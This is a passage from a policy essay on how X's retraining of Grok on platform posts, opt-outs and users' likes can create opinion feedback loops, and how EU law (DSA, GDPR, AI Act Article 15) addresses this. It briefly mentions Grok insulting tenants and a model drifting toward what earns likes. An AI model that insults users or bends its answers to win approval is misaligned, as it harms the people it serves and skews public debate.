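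Regulators would find it much harder to act on an unwanted change in Grok's opinions than on these images. They can recognise an illegal image without knowing how the model produced it. To find that retraining had shifted Grok's answers on rent control, they would need to compare versions of the model and trace the cause, but X's published code leaves out the ranking models and the instructions behind Grok's labels.

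Some provisions of the DSA could help, including researchers' right to access platform data. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the law's transparency rules, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. Musk is challenging the fine with the American government's support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The dispute could delay the evidence outsiders need.

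### What removing some posts does

Keeping one region's posts out of training doesn't stop the cycle elsewhere, and it can change where the cycle settles. Suppose Europeans write a fifth of the posts about rent control and lead with its drawbacks in 30% of them, while everyone else does so in 55%. The overall share is 50%, so a model retrained on all the posts has no lean to amplify. Excluding the European posts raises the share to 55%, which gives the model a lean toward the drawbacks to amplify.

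Leaving out the Europeans' posts raises the human rate in the training data to 55%. Under Hardt's formula, a feedback strength of 0.5 would then bring the model to about 60%, and one of 0.9 to 88%. These figures are invented, and the second feedback strength is very high, but a privacy rule that removes a fifth of the posts could in theory shift a model's answers far more than one would expect from losing that many posts.

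Europeans would also remain part of the feedback loop because they could still tag Grok, like its replies and argue with people whose posts the developer does use. An American who changed their mind after such an argument would pass some of the Europeans' influence on to the next version of Grok.

Opt-outs have a similar effect within a region. If 1,000 tenants and 1,000 landlords post about rent control, and 30% of the tenants opt out but only 10% of the landlords do, tenants make up 44% of those whose posts remain. The effect could grow if people opt out because of the model's behaviour. Tenants whom Grok had insulted might opt out, leaving the next version with even less text from tenants. This is a sampling loop, even though nobody has left the platform.

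None of this is a good reason to deny people an opt-out. A developer who knows roughly which groups are missing can give more weight to data from similar people who stayed, or pay for reference data from people who agree to provide it. But a regulator who checks only whether each person had a choice will not notice that the remaining data has become one-sided.

### The companies' case for platform data

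Companies have practical reasons to train on their platforms' posts. SpaceX told investors that X's users generate about 350 million posts a day, and that the combination of real-time data from X and SpaceX's own computing power and model gives it "a significant strategic advantage". New posts contain slang, news and arguments that older text lacks. A company that owns the platform also doesn't have to buy this material.

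Meta argues that a model needs Europeans' posts to understand their dialects, humour and local references. The rent-control example gives this some support, because a model trained without those posts can end up further from Europeans' views as well as their vocabulary. Excluding the posts protects Europeans' privacy but makes the model somewhat less useful to them.

These arguments best support training on posts that people wrote independently of the model. They give much less reason to train on the model's own replies, from which a developer can learn little about dialects or the news. Reactions are a harder case because ratings can help a developer detect faults, as OpenAI found, but the developer can use them this way without rewarding the model for likes.

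### Training on reactions

None of the decisions and orders described here specifically restricts training a model on reactions to its own posts. The GDPR applies to a like as long as the company can connect it to a person. But once X has added up the likes on one of Grok's replies, the total identifies nobody. The reply itself isn't a user's post, although it may contain personal data if it discusses someone. A developer that used only such totals as a reward might therefore avoid most of the GDPR's limits, even though rewarding a model this way is the most direct way for users' approval to change it.

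X's opt-out also gives feedback less protection than posts, since it doesn't cover conversations that users rate.

The closest rule is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to *high-risk* systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some decisions in education. A general chatbot that answers people on a social network would not normally qualify. The developer could also argue that Grok doesn't continue to learn after release, because each version's weights stay fixed until the company replaces it.

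Lawmakers could extend this duty to models that large platforms retrain on their own users' posts and reactions. To enforce it, a regulator would need to see the training logs and test old versions of the model alongside new ones, so the law would have to require companies to keep the logs and the old versions.
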